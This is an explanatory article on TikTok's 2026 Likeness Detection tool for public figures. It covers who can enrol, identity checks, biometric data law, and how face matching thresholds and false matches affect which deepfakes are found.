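# How TikTok's Likeness Detection Tool finds and handles deepfakes of public figures

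## What did TikTok launch in November 2026?

Likeness Detection is an opt-in tool on TikTok, the short-video platform of the Chinese company ByteDance. It searches TikTok for AI-generated videos that seem to show an enrolled person's face and lets that person report any it finds. TikTok announced the tool in London on 19 November 2026, four months after news of a small test in the United States. It is gradually opening the tool to politicians, officials and creators (people who post videos to an audience, often for a living).

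TikTok has published little about how the tool works internally. Most of what outsiders know comes from press reports, some about the July test and others about the November launch, and details of one may not apply to the other.

### Deepfakes, likenesses and AI-generated content

A person's likeness is their recognisable appearance. It can also include their voice, but in July TikTok's US spokesperson described a search for faces. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or sound recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026), an AFP news agency story, uses the word more broadly for any text, image, video or sound that appears real but comes from AI, which would include a convincing video of someone who does not exist. The narrower meaning suits this subject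 better because a tool that compares faces needs a real face to start from.

TikTok's own term, "AI-generated content", is much broader. It covers images, video or audio that someone made or substantially edited with AI, whether or not a real person appears. It includes both a talking cartoon dog and a forged speech by a prime minister. For several years TikTok has required creators to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. TikTok (2025) described adding context to these labels so that viewers can see whether a label came from the creator, TikTok's own AI tools or its automatic detection. The number of labeled videos has passed 5 billion, according to IT之家's *TikTok上线AI深度伪造检测工具，为创造者推出“肖像检测”功能* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of TikTok's press release.

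Viewers can learn from a label that AI was used in a video, but not whether the person shown agreed to appear in it. Likeness Detection is meant for videos made without that consent, such as a clip that is correctly labelled but shows a politician saying things they never said.

An AI copy of a person can use their words without their face. In July 2025 a rumour spread on TikTok that the authorities were installing incinerators at "Alligator Alcatraz", a state-run immigration detention centre in the Florida Everglades. There was no evidence for it, but one video repeating it drew nearly 20 million views. Michigan Public's *This TikTok video is fake, but every word was taken from a* (2025) describes one account that showed a realistic-looking but fake TikToker speaking a real creator's words. The 20 million figure doesn't measure how many people saw this fake. A search for the original speaker's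 face would not find a copy that gives their words to an invented face.

Deepfakes are fairly common in politics, and they copy the faces of other people as well as politicians. CP24's story on the launch links to an earlier one about deepfakes that used Canadian influencers' faces to spread political disinformation. This overlap helps explain why one tool serves both officeholders and people who make videos about cooking or football.

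### From the July test to the London announcement

The tool first became public on 17 July 2026, when Matt Navarra, a social media consultant, posted on X that TikTok was testing it with some US creators. Priyadarshini (2026) reported the test the same day in *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*. YouTube already had a tool of the same name and had extended it to a pilot group of officials, journalists and political candidates.

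Zachary Kizer, a TikTok spokesperson in the US, confirmed the test to The Verge. He said only that "some" creators were involved, and Net Influencer's *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube’s Playbook on Deepfakes* noted that TikTok had not said how many were taking part or when the test would expand. Malik (2026), in *TikTok to Let Creators Detect Fake AI Copies of Them*, described the group as small. Both accounts of the test mention only creators, and politicians and government officials are not mentioned until November.

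TikTok announced Likeness Detection at its third Safety and Innovation Forum, held in London on Thursday 19 November 2026. *TikTok dévoile deux nouveaux outils de détection d’IA générative* (Phelippeaux, 2026), an article on the French site Les Gens d'Internet, reports that about ten European news outlets attended. Valiant Richey, whose job at TikTok covers partnerships and elections worldwide, presented the tool alongside a public web page where anyone can check whether a file came from ByteDance's own AI tools. The EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, had already noted a preview of that page over the summer. TikTok also announced new tools and resources for parents and schools at the forum, as *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports.

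TikTok published two posts in its online newsroom to accompany the event, one summarising the forum and one about AI-generated content. IT之家, staying close to the company's wording, reports that the tool helps eligible creators find and flag AI-generated content on TikTok that may use their likeness without authorisation. The word "may" is important because TikTok is promising only to identify possible matches for review, not to determine whether they are unauthorised likenesses.

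Most European coverage followed on Friday 20 November and put more emphasis on politicians. Euronews' *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures to fight back* (2026) presented the feature as one aimed at politicians, while AFP named politicians and accounts with many followers. AFP also wrote that TikTok had announced the global launch on "Friday", a day later than other reports said. But the same story quotes a TikTok official speaking at the event on Thursday, so 19 November is the more likely date of the announcement. AFP discloses in the story that TikTok pays it, along with more than a dozen other fact-checking organisations, to verify videos in several countries.

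TikTok intends to offer the tool worldwide, but in the week of the announcement only a handful of creators had it, according to Phelippeaux, who wrote that TikTok would widen access over the coming months. AFP called this a "global launch" but added that the rollout was gradual, and IT之家 likewise described a step-by-step release to the whole world. None of the three reports says how many people had the tool, lists the countries or gives an end date for the rollout. Politicians who read about the launch in November could not assume that they already had access.

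### The 2027 elections and the Digital Services Act

TikTok tied the tool to elections. At the London event, Francesca Scapolo, who leads the company's government relations for European elections, called protecting their integrity "one of the most critical responsibilities that we have at TikTok". Scapolo said the tool would help politicians and governments to identify "potentially AI-generated content that has been shared potentially without their consent". Both uses of "potentially" are accurate, because a search can be wrong about whether AI made a video and cannot establish whether the person shown gave permission.

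AFP named Italy, France and Greece among the countries voting in 2027. France elects a president in the spring, and Italy and Greece are due to elect parliaments. Закон і Бізнес's *Полювання на дипфейки* (2026), an article from a Ukrainian legal newspaper, put the number of EU countries with election campaigns in the following twelve months at nine, but gave no source. If TikTok takes several months to widen access, some French candidates may not get the tool until their campaign is well under way.

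Platforms also have a legal reason to prepare. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" that arise from their design and use. These risks include actual or foreseeable harm to civic discourse and electoral processes. Platforms must also assess the risks before they introduce a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them.

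Article 35 requires the platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. It lists possible measures, such as changes to content moderation or to the system that recommends videos. One measure covers deepfakes, although the article doesn't use that word. It suggests prominently marking generated or manipulated media that resembles real people and falsely appears authentic, and giving users an easy way to indicate such material. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

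Neither article requires a platform to search for particular people's faces. But a company that must explain every year what it has done about election risks has an obvious use for such a tool, and a reason to announce it before a year with many elections. That motive is an inference from the law and the timing; Scapolo spoke of responsibility rather than legal duty.

TikTok has particular reason to be careful about elections. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The European Commission then opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act into how the company handled election risks. Net Influencer, summarising TikTok's own figures, reported that the company removed six covert networks aimed at Romanian audiences in 2024. A seller of fake engagement ran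 one of them, which had 27,217 accounts. Likeness Detection would do little against such a network, which makes real or invented voices look popular and doesn't need to forge anyone's face.

Press accounts of the launch also mention the EU's AI Act. Kitson (2026), in *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, wrote that the Act came into force on 2 August and requires clear labels on synthetic content. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its transparency rules began to apply in August 2026. Those rules fall mainly on companies that supply AI systems and on professional users. The duty to manage election risks on a platform comes instead from the Digital Services Act.

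### From enrolment to decision

To use the tool, a person opts in and verifies their identity through an outside company. TikTok then searches for AI-generated content that may contain their face. In the July test, the system scanned newly uploaded videos, according to Net Influencer. In November, Kitson and Закон і Бізнес described checks across the platform but didn't specify whether these include older uploads. When the system finds a resemblance, it shows the person the matching video or account. Phelippeaux described a dashboard that lists the matches, and Kitson described notifications. The person reviews the matches and reports any that use their likeness without permission. TikTok then investigates the report and decides what to do under its Community Guidelines, the rules on what people may post.

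A match therefore suggests only that a face resembles the public figure's. The video may show someone else, or it may show the public figure in a video they approved. Even a real deepfake reaches TikTok's reviewers as a complaint for them to judge. Kitson and Закон і Бізнес both wrote that reports go to TikTok's safety staff, but it is less certain how much of the judging people do. AFP noted in its launch story that TikTok had said in 2025 that better technology would let it cut moderation jobs.

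Likeness Detection starts its search with a particular person, while TikTok's existing methods for finding AI-generated content start with a suspicious video. TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* listed those methods as automated detection, alerts from experts and fact-checkers, searches for known clips or keywords, and reports from users. The new tool also involves the person being imitated, who is the only one who knows whether they said the words or agreed to the use of their face.

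A likeness detection tool could find deepfakes that TikTok's other checks miss. TikTok says it removes more than 99% of rule-breaking AI content before any user reports it, a figure IT之家 repeats, but that percentage can include only content TikTok has recognised as rule-breaking. It leaves out, for example, a deepfake of a regional minister that no moderator, fact-checker or viewer has questioned. A search for the minister's face might find that video if the minister has enrolled.

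## Who can enrol, and what happens to their face data?

Accounts of the launch disagree about who may use Likeness Detection. Anyone who enrols must pass an identity check, which included a live selfie at least in the US test. TikTok says it does not keep a user's identity document and uses facial information only to look for matches. But to keep searching, it must store a face template, the list of numbers that a face recognition model computes from a face.

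### Who is eligible

Reports differ on who can enrol. AFP's launch story, which CP24 carried, lists politicians and "accounts with a large number of followers". Kitson mentions politicians and government officials but not creators, while Phelippeaux mentions creators and public figures. According to IT之家, TikTok's press release offered the tool to "eligible creators" but gave no criteria.

These descriptions are compatible if TikTok counts anyone who posts videos as a creator. A minister with an account might then qualify through public office and a cookery creator through audience size, but this is only an inference.

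*TikTok lanza una herramienta abierta para detectar contenidos creados con inteligencia artificial* (2026), a report by the Spanish news site Libertad Digital, differs from the other reports on two points. It says the tool is for "verified creators" and looks for misuse of a person's voice as well as their face. "Verified" might refer to TikTok's blue badge, which confirms that an account belongs to the person it names, but it more likely refers to the identity check at enrolment, since none of the other reports mentions a badge. The claim about voice is doubtful because TikTok's US spokesperson mentioned only facial information in July.

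None of these five reports gives a follower threshold, an age limit or a list of countries. A head of government would presumably qualify under any rule, but a town councillor with 900 followers might not. It is also unclear whether journalists qualify. YouTube included them in its 2026 pilot, but the reports of TikTok's launch don't mention them.

TikTok already has a category for accounts belonging to governments, politicians and political parties, which it uses to restrict their advertising and fundraising. It could use the same category to decide which politicians can enrol in the tool, though none of the reports mentions this.

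The age limit matters because TikTok accepts users from age 13, and some creators build large audiences before they are adults. YouTube's tool is only for people over 18. TikTok may well have the same rule, but this is a guess based on the fact that its tool also requires an identity document and consent to face matching.

### People without an account, and their staff

A politician probably needs a TikTok account to enrol. AFP refers to "accounts", and Phelippeaux describes a dashboard where the person sees the matches. None of the launch reports mentions a way to enrol without an account.

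This could exclude some likely targets. The European Commission and the British government banned TikTok from official devices in 2023, and some officials avoid the app altogether. If someone forges a video of such an official, viewers have no genuine account to compare it with.

Many politicians also leave their social media to a press office. Staff can't take the live selfie for them, so the politician would have to complete at least that step themselves. It is less clear whether an aide could then review the matches. On YouTube, according to its help page, a channel's managers and editors can review matches and report videos for an enrolled owner or manager without verifying their own identity. Each person who wants YouTube to search for their face must still submit their own document and selfie.

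When several people share a Google account on YouTube, it becomes tied to the first person who completes a payment check, and anyone else who tries to enrol gets a name mismatch. YouTube advises teams to give each member a separate login. A campaign team that shares one TikTok password could have a similar problem, although TikTok hasn't described how it links an identity to an account.

### Does the rollout include the United States?

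It probably does, but none of the launch reports confirms it. A separate company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, has run TikTok in the United States since 22 January 2026, after a 2024 US law required ByteDance to give up control of the American business or face a ban. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the new company, and Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took 15% each.

The joint venture is responsible for US users' data and for moderating what they see. It has its own terms of service, and in April 2026 it filed its own moderation report with California's attorney general. In that filing, TikTok says thousands of safety professionals work alongside automated systems.

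It is unclear whether Americans are included. AFP and IT之家 describe the rollout as worldwide. The July test involved US creators and took place after the joint venture took over, so the tool has already run under the new arrangement. But TikTok made the November announcement in London, and Hutchinson links to the European edition of its newsroom. An American senator would need to check in the app.

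The split also makes it unclear where TikTok searches for deepfakes. If someone in Ohio posted a deepfake of a French presidential candidate, TikTok would have to compare the candidate's face template with a video whose uploader's data the joint venture controls to find it. The same problem would arise in reverse if a French account posted a fake of an American creator. The two companies share videos, since Americans can still watch foreign ones, but neither has explained whether they also share face templates or matches.

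### How a person enrols

The fullest description of enrolment comes from the US test. Net Influencer reported that creators verified their identities through Jumio, an American company that checks identities for businesses, with an ID check and a "real-time selfie scan". In November, Kitson referred only to a "certified third party service" and didn't say who certified it. TikTok may use Jumio elsewhere, or a different company in each region.

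The person first opts in, which gives TikTok permission to process their face but does not verify their identity. They then show an identity document. In such checks, the person usually photographs a passport, identity card or driving licence, and software examines its layout, security features and printed data for signs of forgery. Passing these checks is good evidence that the document is genuine, but the person showing it could have stolen it.

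The verifier compares the face in the selfie with the photo on the document to check that they belong to the same person. It also has to make sure that a live person is in front of the camera, which such systems may do by asking the person to turn their head or by analysing depth and reflected light. This check matters more for public figures than for most people, because an impostor could easily find a photo or video of a minister to hold up to the camera. A determined attacker might feed a deepfake directly into the app in place of the camera image, and verification companies try to detect that too.

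Together these checks establish that a living person matches a genuine document in a particular name, but not that this Maria Rossi is the member of parliament rather than one of her many namesakes. TikTok would need something else to confirm that, such as an official email address or an account it has already verified.

A weak identity check would be dangerous because people could enrol with someone else's face. A stalker could get a list of videos in which their victim seems to appear, and a political opponent could report a candidate's genuine videos as fakes. YouTube says it asks for identification partly to prevent "fraudulent and abusive uses".

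YouTube uses the selfie both to verify identity and as a reference when searching for matches. It also searches using images of the person's face from their own uploads. TikTok probably uses its selfie in the same two ways, because its disclosure to people in the US test referred to face-related data used for both purposes. It is unknown whether TikTok also uses a person's existing videos.

YouTube warns that verification can take up to five days. TikTok hasn't given a figure for its own tool, so a candidate would do better to enrol before a campaign starts than to wait until a fake appears.

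### What TikTok keeps

Kizer, the US spokesperson, gave TikTok's main public statement about this data in July. "TikTok does not retain ID documents," he said, and facial information "is used only for likeness matching" and to help identify possible unauthorised uses.

The sentence about documents applies to TikTok but not to Jumio, which has to handle the document to check it and may keep a copy for some time. It also doesn't make clear whether TikTok keeps details read from the document, such as a legal name or date of birth. YouTube keeps the person's legal name and uses it to fill in removal requests.

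Kizer's sentence about faces limits how TikTok may use the data but not how long it may keep it. The system must keep some record of a person's face to check new uploads for it. TikTok could delete the selfie and keep only the template, but the template is still face data and can still be used to recognise the person.

Phelippeaux wrote that TikTok doesn't record personal information, to minimise data collection. This can't be literally true, because the tool recognises a particular person and sends the results to their account. It may be a shortened version of the statement about ID documents.

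YouTube has published much more about its own tool than TikTok has, and the table compares the two. YouTube's terms show what data a similar service needs to keep, but they don't apply to TikTok.

| | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Does not retain it, according to Kizer in July | Stores information from it in the person's payments profile, where they can delete it |
| Selfie and face template | Uses facial information only for matching, according to Kizer; no storage period in his statement or the launch reports | Stores both for up to three years after the person last signed in |
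| Leaving the tool | No procedure in Kizer's statement or the launch reports | Deletes the selfie video, template and stored legal name; the search may take 24 hours to stop |
| Improving the detection software | Not mentioned by Kizer | Uses face and voice templates only if the person ticks an optional box |
| Staff access to the selfie | Not mentioned by Kizer | May show a screenshot to staff who review the person's removal requests |

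YouTube counts its three years from the person's last sign-in, so the template of someone who uses the site every week could stay there indefinitely. People who opt out also lose access to their list of matches, so a politician who might need those videos as evidence should save the details first.

TikTok's tool is opt-in, so presumably people can also opt out. But a company can stop searching for a face without deleting the face template, so a person who wants to leave needs to know whether TikTok will do both. The places to check are the consent screen and the privacy notice it links to.

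### What the law requires

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely, unless one of ten exceptions applies. A photo of a politician's face becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that allows the person to be picked out, which is the purpose of a face template. Britain has kept the same rule since leaving the EU.

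Explicit consent is the exception that suits an opt-in tool. The person must clearly state that they agree to this particular use of their face, after learning what it involves. Accepting TikTok's general terms would not be enough. People must also be free to refuse. Someone who declines to enrol can still report a deepfake in the ordinary way, which helps TikTok argue that they have a free choice.

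The GDPR also covers some points that TikTok's public statements leave out. When TikTok collects European politicians' data, it must tell them how long it will keep the data or how it will decide. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and once a politician withdraws it, TikTok must erase the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping it.

The politician's consent doesn't cover the other people whose faces the software has to examine to find the politician's, and they may never have heard of the tool. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, discussed a similar case in its guidelines on video surveillance, in which a hotel wants its cameras to recognise VIP guests who have given explicit consent. The Board concluded that the system would be unlawful unless all the other guests it scanned had consented too.

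YouTube relies on consent for enrolled people and on "legitimate interests" for the rest of the processing. Legitimate interests can justify many ordinary uses of data, but they are not among the exceptions in Article 9, so YouTube's position depends on that article not covering its scan of other faces. YouTube says its system can't identify anyone who hasn't enrolled and that it discards their data immediately. That argument might not succeed, because the hotel's cameras could not have identified the other guests by name either. A regulator might still treat videos that people chose to publish differently from cameras in a lobby. TikTok has to solve the same problem, which its spokesperson's July statement did not address.

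The United States has no general federal law on biometric data. The strictest state law is Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers scans of face geometry. Before collecting a scan, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must get the person's written release, which can be signed electronically. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and must destroy it once the original purpose ends or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. YouTube's three-year limit resembles this rule and may well come from it.

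Individuals can sue under the Illinois act without proving they lost money. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Both companies in TikTok's US test have settled such claims. Jumio's settlement, over its face scans, was for $7 million in 2020. In 2021 TikTok agreed to pay $92 million over claims that included collecting users' face data without the consent Illinois requires, though it denied wrongdoing.

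TikTok's notice in the US test told creators that the data "may constitute biometric data under applicable law". The cautious "may" suits a company that operates in many places with different legal definitions. For someone in Illinois or the EU, a template that TikTok uses to recognise their face almost certainly counts as biometric data. The notice alone would not satisfy the law in either place, because both also require the person's agreement.

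### The objection to giving a platform one's face

A person has to give TikTok a verified copy of their face to find out whether strangers are misusing it. If that data leaks, they can't replace their face as they would a password.

Enrolment gives the company a clear recording of the face, a confirmed link to a legal identity and permission to process the two together. This adds some privacy risk even for a prime minister, who already appears in thousands of online pictures from which anyone with face recognition software could compute a template. The added risk is larger for a creator who works under a pseudonym.

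TikTok's history makes some people less willing to take that risk. In June 2021, a few months after agreeing to the $92 million settlement, TikTok changed its US privacy policy so that it could collect "faceprints and voiceprints" from users' videos. *TikTok sneakily changed its privacy policy to collect biometric data* (Fabiani, 2021) reported that the company could not confirm which product developments required this, and that US senators were asking questions. The change did not apply in the EU. An article in Pursuit, a University of Melbourne publication, objected that such data amounts to a digital replica of a person's appearance and behaviour. Kizer's 2026 statement is much narrower than that policy because it concerns people who have opted in and names a purpose.

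TikTok's privacy terms sometimes alarm the public even when they aren't new. When the US joint venture took over in January 2026, many users panicked at a reference to immigration data in the privacy policy, but Fortune pointed out that the wording was old.

European officials have a more specific worry about access from China. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, TikTok's main privacy regulator in the EU, fined the company €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data without adequate protection. TikTok had told the regulator that it did not store this data in China, but later disclosed that it had found a limited amount on servers there. TikTok appealed, and said it had never received a request for European users' data from the Chinese authorities. The case didn't concern face templates, but a defence minister deciding whether to enrol could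 reasonably ask where TikTok will store the template and who can open it.

### The dispute over YouTube's enrolment data

YouTube faced a different concern, that its parent company, Google, could use enrolment data to train AI. CNBC reported in December 2025 that the sign-up form for YouTube's tool linked to Google's general privacy policy, under which Google may use public content, including biometric information, to help train its AI models. Executives Dan Neely of Vermillio and Luke Arrigoni of Loti, whose companies help celebrities protect their likenesses, said they would not currently advise clients to enrol. Arrigoni worried that Google could connect a person's name to their facial biometrics and create a synthetic version of them.

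YouTube replied that Google had never used creators' biometric data to train AI models. It told CNBC that it was reviewing the wording of the form but not changing the underlying policy. Neely and Arrigoni had a commercial interest in the argument, since both sell services that compete with YouTube's free tool. They objected to what the terms would permit, and neither produced evidence that Google had misused anyone's face.

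An April 2026 version of YouTube's help page distinguishes between training generative AI models, which can produce new images and videos, and training the detection models that recognise faces. YouTube says it doesn't use enrolment data to train generative models "without your consent". The optional box covers training for detection models, and people can untick it later. This answers much of the objection, but it doesn't rule out generative training for someone who agrees to it, so each consent request is still worth reading carefully.

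Staying out of the tool would not keep a creator's face out of Google's AI. YouTube confirmed in 2025 that Google trains some of its models on YouTube videos. The promise about enrolment data covers only the selfie and what YouTube derives from it for the tool, not the creator's ordinary uploads.

Kizer's statement about TikTok appears stricter. If TikTok uses facial information "only" for matching and finding unauthorised uses, it can't train a video generator on that information. It's less clear whether TikTok could use it to improve the matching software, because TikTok could argue that this is part of matching. Kizer was also describing a US test to a news outlet. For a politician who enrols in Paris or Dublin, the terms they accept there will matter more than his description.

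## How does the tool find a person's face in uploaded videos?

TikTok almost certainly uses standard face recognition. Software computes a face template for each face it finds in a video, then measures how closely that template resembles the enrolled person's. TikTok has not published which model it uses, how close the resemblance must be, or whether it searches videos posted before the person enrolled. YouTube's help page is the closest published description of such a tool, and general research on face recognition explains many of the steps that both companies leave out.

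### What the tool searches

In the US test, TikTok told creators on the sign-up screens that it would search AI-generated content for their likeness, and Net Influencer reported that the system scanned newly uploaded posts. The software therefore has to determine whether AI made or altered a video and whether an enrolled person's face appears in it.

The tool could check for AI before or after it searches for faces. If TikTok checks for AI first, it can limit the face search to videos that carry an AI label or that its detectors flag. That takes less computing and avoids scanning faces in ordinary videos. But deepfakes good enough to pass as real footage would never reach the face search, and those are the ones a politician most needs to find. If TikTok searches for faces first, it has to scan every upload, but it can then use a looser check for AI because only a few videos will contain the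 politician's face.

The wording of the sign-up screens suggests that TikTok checks for AI before it looks for faces. YouTube seems to start with faces, since according to its help page it searches newly uploaded videos in general and the results can include genuine footage.

### From a video to a face template

Neighbouring frames in a video are almost identical, so the software usually samples some of them, perhaps one per second. For example, a 30-second clip of a fake minister announcing that polling stations will close early contains 900 frames at 30 frames per second, and the software would check about 30 of them. This saves a lot of work, but it can miss a face that appears for only half a second.

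A face detector then draws a box around every face in each sampled frame. In this clip it might find the minister, a press officer in the background and a portrait on the wall. The software locates the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, then rotates and scales each face so that these points always fall in roughly the same places. Without this step, called alignment, a tilted head could look like a different person.

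Next, a neural network converts each aligned face into a template, often a list of 512 numbers. Individual numbers don't correspond to features such as nose width or eye colour. Developers train the network on millions of photos labelled by person, adjusting it until photos of the same person produce similar lists and photos of different people produce dissimilar ones. The trained network can largely ignore differences in lighting or expression, even in faces it has never processed, so the minister doesn't have to be in the training photos.

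The enrolled person's template has to come from the same model, because templates from different models aren't comparable. If TikTok replaced its model, it would have to compute every template again, either from selfies it had kept or from new ones.

The images that YouTube takes from a person's own uploads probably improve the template, because a selfie shows one haircut in one room, mostly from the front, while a deepfake might show them from the side, at a lectern, under stage lights.

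### Measuring the resemblance

The usual way to compare two templates, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

To get a · b, the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. If you picture each template as an arrow, the formula gives the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The result is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

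If templates had three numbers instead of 512, the minister's enrolled template might be (0.6, 0.8, 0). A face in the clip with the template (0.8, 0.6, 0) would score 0.96 against it, which is very close, while the press officer's template, (0.8, −0.6, 0), would score 0. With real templates, two photos of the same person usually score well below 1 because pose, lighting and age affect the template, while two strangers usually score near 0. The score is not a probability, so 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance that the faces belong to the same person.

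The 30 sampled frames give 30 scores for the minister's face, and the software has to combine them. It can follow the face from frame to frame and average its templates, which reduces the effect of a blurred frame or a blink. Or it can take the highest score, which catches a face that is clear for only a moment. But taking the highest score also adds some false matches, because a stranger who appears in 30 frames gets 30 chances to resemble the minister by accident. These chances aren't independent, since the frames show the same stranger.

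The system reports a match if the combined score is above a threshold. The system's operator chooses the threshold, and that choice largely determines which matches an enrolled person sees.

### False matches and misses

Two error rates describe how well a face matcher works at a given threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The miss rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses. Only a better model or better images can reduce both.

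The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, regularly tests face recognition software from companies around the world. In March 2026, the industry news site Biometric Update reported that an Iris ID algorithm in these tests missed 1.08% of pairs of border photos at a false match rate of one in a million, ranking 112th among more than 350 algorithms in that category.

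NIST also runs one-to-many tests, in which software compares a new photo with a collection of enrolled people. *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech Wire, 2024) reported that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people in one such test. TikTok's search is similar because the system has to compare each face in a new video with every enrolled person's template.

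False matches across the platform therefore increase as more people enrol. With 10,000 enrolled people and a false match rate of one in a million, each new face would have about a 1% chance of being wrongly matched to someone. The minister's list wouldn't get longer, because only one of those 10,000 comparisons uses the minister's template.

TikTok probably could not match NIST's figures on its own videos, where people often move, turn away or stand in poor light. In the border photos, people stand in front of an official camera and mostly look towards it.

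NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes two ways to use a one-to-many search. An investigator can set the threshold to zero and review the closest candidates, however weak their scores, while an automatic system reports only candidates that score above a higher threshold. Likeness Detection combines the two. A threshold has to remove nearly all videos, because nobody could review every upload, and the enrolled person then reviews the rest, as an investigator would.

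The right threshold also depends on what happens after a match. If the enrolled person reviews each match, dismissing a false one takes a few seconds. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) reports that YouTube's tool can now block matches. Any automatic blocking would need a stricter threshold than a list for review, since a false match would affect someone else's innocent video.

### How many matches would be correct?

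Even when the false match rate is low, most of the matches on a list can be wrong. The figures below are invented to show why, and do not describe TikTok's tool.

Suppose the system searches one million videos for the minister's face. It finds 95% of deepfakes of the minister and wrongly matches 1 in every 100,000 videos that don't show the minister. If the million videos include 40 deepfakes of the minister, the system finds 38 of them and adds about 10 false matches. The minister sees about 48 videos, and about 79% of these matches are correct.

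Now suppose there are only 4 deepfakes. The system finds 3.8 of them on average, but it still makes about 10 false matches, because almost all of the million videos are the same as before. Only about 28% of the matches are now correct, even though the software's accuracy hasn't changed.

The general formula is:

share correct = (D × h) / (D × h + V × f)

D is the number of deepfakes, h is the share of them the system finds, V is the number of other videos, and f is the false match rate per video. The next table adds a looser and a stricter threshold, again with invented rates.

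| Threshold | False match rate | Deepfakes found | Share correct with 40 deepfakes | Share correct with 4 deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 28% | 4% |
| Middle | 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 79% | 28% |
| Strict | 1 in 1,000,000 | 85% | 97% | 77% |

With 40 deepfakes, the loose threshold finds one or two more than the middle one but adds about 90 false matches. The strict threshold leaves about one false match but misses six deepfakes. A candidate in the last week of a campaign might gladly look through 100 wrong videos to find one more fake, but a cooking creator with no staff probably wouldn't. Neither TikTok nor YouTube has described a setting that would let enrolled people choose a threshold.

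A head of state whom many people imitate would tend to get a fairly accurate list. A regional politician with one or two deepfakes a year could get a list of mostly false matches, and might stop checking it before an actual deepfake appears.

One million videos is also a small number for TikTok. IT之家 reported 5 billion labelled videos. If TikTok compared one person's template with all of them at a false match rate of one in a million, that person would get about 5,000 false matches. Reducing this to 50 would require a rate of one in 100 million. Searching only new uploads spreads the work over time, but the system still needs a very low false match rate.

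False matches also affect some people more than others. Most people have few close lookalikes on the platform, but a politician who resembles a popular gamer might be shown that gamer's videos every day. A sibling could cause the same problem, and an identical twin almost certainly would. The system could use dismissed videos to avoid repeat matches, for example by no longer showing the enrolled person that uploader's face, but this would mean keeping some record of a stranger's face or account.

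### Why a face match does not show that a video is fake

A face template is meant to capture only the identity of the person in the picture, so a genuine interview with the minister and a skilful deepfake of the minister should both score highly. The better the deepfake, the closer the two scores should be. Face matching can narrow millions of videos down to those that seem to show the minister, but finding out whether AI was involved requires a separate check.

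YouTube acknowledges on its help page that, during its own tool's experimental phase, enrolled people may see videos of their actual faces, such as short clips from their own videos that other channels have uploaded. A politician could see many of these, because broadcasters, supporters and opponents all post genuine clips of speeches. TikTok's tool might show fewer if it checks for AI first, but it could still show a real speech that somebody had edited with AI, perhaps only to sharpen the picture or replace the background.

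Raising the threshold filters out lookalikes but not genuine footage of the person, which often scores higher than a deepfake. A higher threshold could therefore drop the deepfakes from the matches and keep the real clips.

### Deepfakes that drift from the original face

The face in an AI-generated video may be slightly wrong, which is a difficulty that border photos don't have. A video generator that starts from one photo of the minister has to generate every later frame, and the face can drift towards that of someone similar.

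*Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) measured this drift. The researchers used ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model, to compare faces in generated videos with the same people's faces in real ones. Videos from Wan 2.2, a generator made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had an average similarity of 0.578. After the researchers trained the generator further, rewarding it for keeping the face recognisable, the average rose to 0.694. In case the generator was only exploiting quirks of ArcFace, they measured the videos again with a second face recognition model. The scores were almost the same, which suggests that the faces really had become more alike.

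Strangers usually score near zero with such models, so even 0.578 is a strong resemblance, and many systems would count it as a match. But if heavy compression and a turned head lower the score further, a fake that most viewers would recognise could fall below the threshold. Viewers can also use hair, clothes, the setting and the caption, most of which a face template leaves out.

An average also hides how many individual videos would meet a given threshold. Suppose one generator's faces always score 0.58, while half of another's score 0.90 and half score 0.26. Both average 0.58, but a threshold of 0.40 would catch every video from the first generator and only half of those from the second. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026), a benchmark for still images, therefore also reports the match rate, which is the share of generated faces that still count as the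 enrolled person, at increasingly strict thresholds. Reporting match rates this way for video would be more useful than an average to anyone choosing a threshold for likeness detection.

Video generators are getting better at keeping a face consistent, even in scenes that used to be difficult. *FaithfulFaces* (2026) is a method for preserving a person's face as the head turns, and its demonstrations include people who start with their back to the camera and slowly turn around. *Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation via Agentic Enhancement and Semantic Repair* (2026) describes a system that improves the written prompt, finds errors in the finished video and repairs them with editing software. The system works with commercial video models whose internals are secret, and it won the facial track of a 2026 research competition on generating videos of a particular person. It doesn't require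 retraining a model for each new face, so a forger wouldn't need much material to apply similar methods to a little-known politician.

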